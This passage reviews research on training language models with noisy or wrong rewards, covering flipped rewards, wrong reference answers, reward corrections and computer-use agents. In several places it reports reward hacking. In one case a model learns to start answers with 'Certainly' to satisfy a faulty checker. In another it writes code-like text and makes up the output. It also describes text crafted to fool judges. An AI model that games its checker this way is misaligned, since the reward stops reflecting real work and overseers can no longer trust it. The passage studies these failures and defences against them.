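Several early studies suggested that language models can learn well from very poor rewards. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. Shao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B completely random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of 0, so in theory the model should learn nothing from them. Shao and colleagues also trained the model on reference answers that were supposedly all wrong, and its score came within 5% of the result with correct answers.

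Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of these "wrong" reference answers were correct. The model itself had generated them, and a checker had marked them wrong. In a sample of 20, 8 were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to find all the valid answers to each problem, compared them with the supposedly wrong ones and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data.

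When Zhu and Kang trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct reference answers. It also scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, two American mathematics competitions. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box worked at least as well. They also varied the share of wrong reference answers and found losses at every level. The average loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%, where the loss on AIME was 11.4 points.

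Errors made by people were also harmful. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower when trained on the original 600 examples than when trained on the corrected set.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results with a similar kind of error. They replaced some reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Most models did about as well with up to 30% of the reference answers wrong as with none wrong. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% were wrong. Meta's Llama models did worse on those subjects once half were wrong, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost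 equally fast however many reference answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing them.

### What could reconcile the results

Part of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. The 72.02% that Lv and colleagues report is 67 points above the untrained model but 4 points below the model trained with correct rewards. Those who call training robust emphasize the gain, while Zhu and Kang measure the loss, which can occur at every noise level even when the model improves a lot.

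The studies also tested different kinds of error. With random flips, the checker may reject a correct answer once and accept it the next time. A wrong reference answer makes the checker always reject the correct answer and always accept one particular wrong answer. More attempts at that question only strengthen the mistake, so the model has to learn the right method from other questions. The reward is also easy to get if the reference answer is a mistake the model already makes often. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the average training reward was 149% higher with wrong reference answers than with correct ones.

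Even for random flips, the effect depends on whether verdicts are flipped individually or in whole groups. Gupta and Joshi describe a code-writing experiment by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye in which flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered it by less than 2. A possible reason is that, in a group of eight wrong answers, flipping all eight verdicts leaves the rewards equal, so there is still no update, while flipping one creates an update that favours a wrong answer.

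*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random reward errors with systematic ones, which depend on the content of the answer. Two small models were trained on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors mostly delayed learning. A checker that rejected correct answers in a certain format also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

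Systematic false positives did lasting damage. One checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". OLMo3-7B learned to start its answers with the word and usually still did the calculation, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% when it was trained with a correct checker. When the required word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the checker rewarded the model for writing code-like text and making up the output. Another checker accepted answers that were nearly right. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so the rewards were all equal and learning stalled.

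The initial error rate could not predict these outcomes. As in the shower example, the "python" checker made few errors until the model learned to trigger them. The damage depended on how often the model initially used the word and how much more reward it earned by doing so. A checker that accepted the word only half the time did no lasting harm.

With judges used in practice, too, error rates are not enough to predict how well training will work. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using various language models as judges, and scored the results with three stronger judges. Training with Gemma 4 26B came within 1 point of training with the best judge on average, at about 1% of the cost of grading with the stronger judges. On the hard medical questions, Gemma and Qwen3 8B agreed with the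 stronger judges about equally well (both had an F1 score, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, of about 0.76). But training with Gemma gave some of the best results, while training with Qwen3 8B left the model worse than before. Plesner and colleagues did not establish why. The stronger judges could also share some of the cheaper judges' biases, which would make the results look better than they are.

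A model's prior skill also matters. The Llama and OLMo2 model families gained little or got worse when trained on random rewards. Qwen's gains may partly come from having memorized test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains unsettled, since other researchers attribute them to GRPO's clipping or to the strength of the model.

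To test the role of prior skill, Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of mathematics, then on worked solutions that included the reasoning. The resulting model could improve through reinforcement learning even when 70% of the reference answers were wrong, while Meta's own instruction-trained version could not. This suggests that Llama's problem came from its earlier training rather than its design. Rahman and colleagues also found that Llama's correct answers in mathematics often came with reasoning that did not support them, and that the extra training made this less common.

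But prior skill does not fully explain how well a model tolerates noise. When El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards at random, with 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, the noise lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B's by 27.4, the opposite of the usual pattern. The absence of PPO's clipping from their training setup may have contributed to the large losses, since restoring it in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points.

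### Correcting the rewards

El Mansouri and colleagues adapted surrogate rewards to GRPO. Replacing the observed rewards with surrogates has no effect on its own, because GRPO's advantage formula cancels the scaling and shift that the surrogates introduce. They therefore also replaced the divisor with an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. In another version, they left out the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does.

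Without the division, and with the same error rates for every question, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty for departing from the original model, but it does not change which of the answers in a group are favoured by training. A designer might get much of the same benefit by increasing the learning rate and reducing the penalty.

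A result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, supports this interpretation. When the rewards had 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the correction raised the score of Llama-3.2-1B from 59.84% to 71.04%. With error-free rewards and no correction, the model scored 65.69%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, which helps the model generalize. A simpler explanation is that the reward originally had too little weight in training. If so, the model trained on error-free rewards would also have benefited from the same increase in weight.

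They also tested the correction on existing reward models whose error rates they had to estimate. They set aside a fifth of the GSM8K training data and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. Using these rates in the correction raised the score of Llama-3.2-1B from 52.52% to 59.21% and that of Qwen3-0.6B from 70.90% to 73.20%. On a programming task, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were only 0.1 and 1.5 points. The estimates could be inaccurate, because a model's real mistakes may be harder to spot than altered numbers.

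Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. By El Mansouri and colleagues' argument, using surrogates without the new divisor should change nothing in standard GRPO, but with one reward model it lowered the score from 76.47% to 72.82%. Unless the software introduced some other difference, scores must vary by several points between runs, while the full correction raised them by less than 3 points.

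*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) applied the same correction to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. After each task, a vision-language model classified the final screenshot as a success or a failure. Sumyk and Kosovan estimated the model's error rates separately for each operating system, using tasks they had labelled by hand, and trained the agents with PPO. The table shows success rates on three benchmarks.

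| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent for all systems, raw rewards | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate agents, raw rewards | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate agents, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction raised the success rate by 5.1 points on average when each system had its own agent, and the trained agents ended up 12.6 points above the untrained one. The correction added only 1.6 points when a single agent covered all three systems. Most of the improvement over the untrained agent therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts rather than from the correction. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that the judge's error rates may change as an agent improves and reaches new kinds of screens.

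### Errors that corrections miss

These corrections assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. A method by Cai and colleagues needs only the false-negative rate, which it can estimate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second checker. When the checker rejected certain formats, this method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. But when Zhu and Kang tried it with half of the reference answers wrong, it did no better overall than plain GRPO, even with the true error rates. A single pair of rates does not show which questions have wrong reference answers. Correcting the reference answers was the only remedy that Gupta and Joshi found to work for such errors.

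When the model can trigger false positives, the checker has to improve. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge learned from text that had fooled it. The average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs collapsed because of them. A new search still found text that fooled the improved judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues tried using a perfect checker for some of the training steps. When they used it every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but they had to use it every second step to prevent a collapse. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains only on answers that the checker confidently rejects, so a false positive never earns a reward.

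Gupta and Joshi found no method that works against all three of random errors, wrong reference answers and false positives that the model can trigger. Only seven of the studies they reviewed tested a defence against such false positives during training, each on a single task or a few models. The evidence is also narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

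Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of a checker's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, because a checker that works well at first may fail later. One checker that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.
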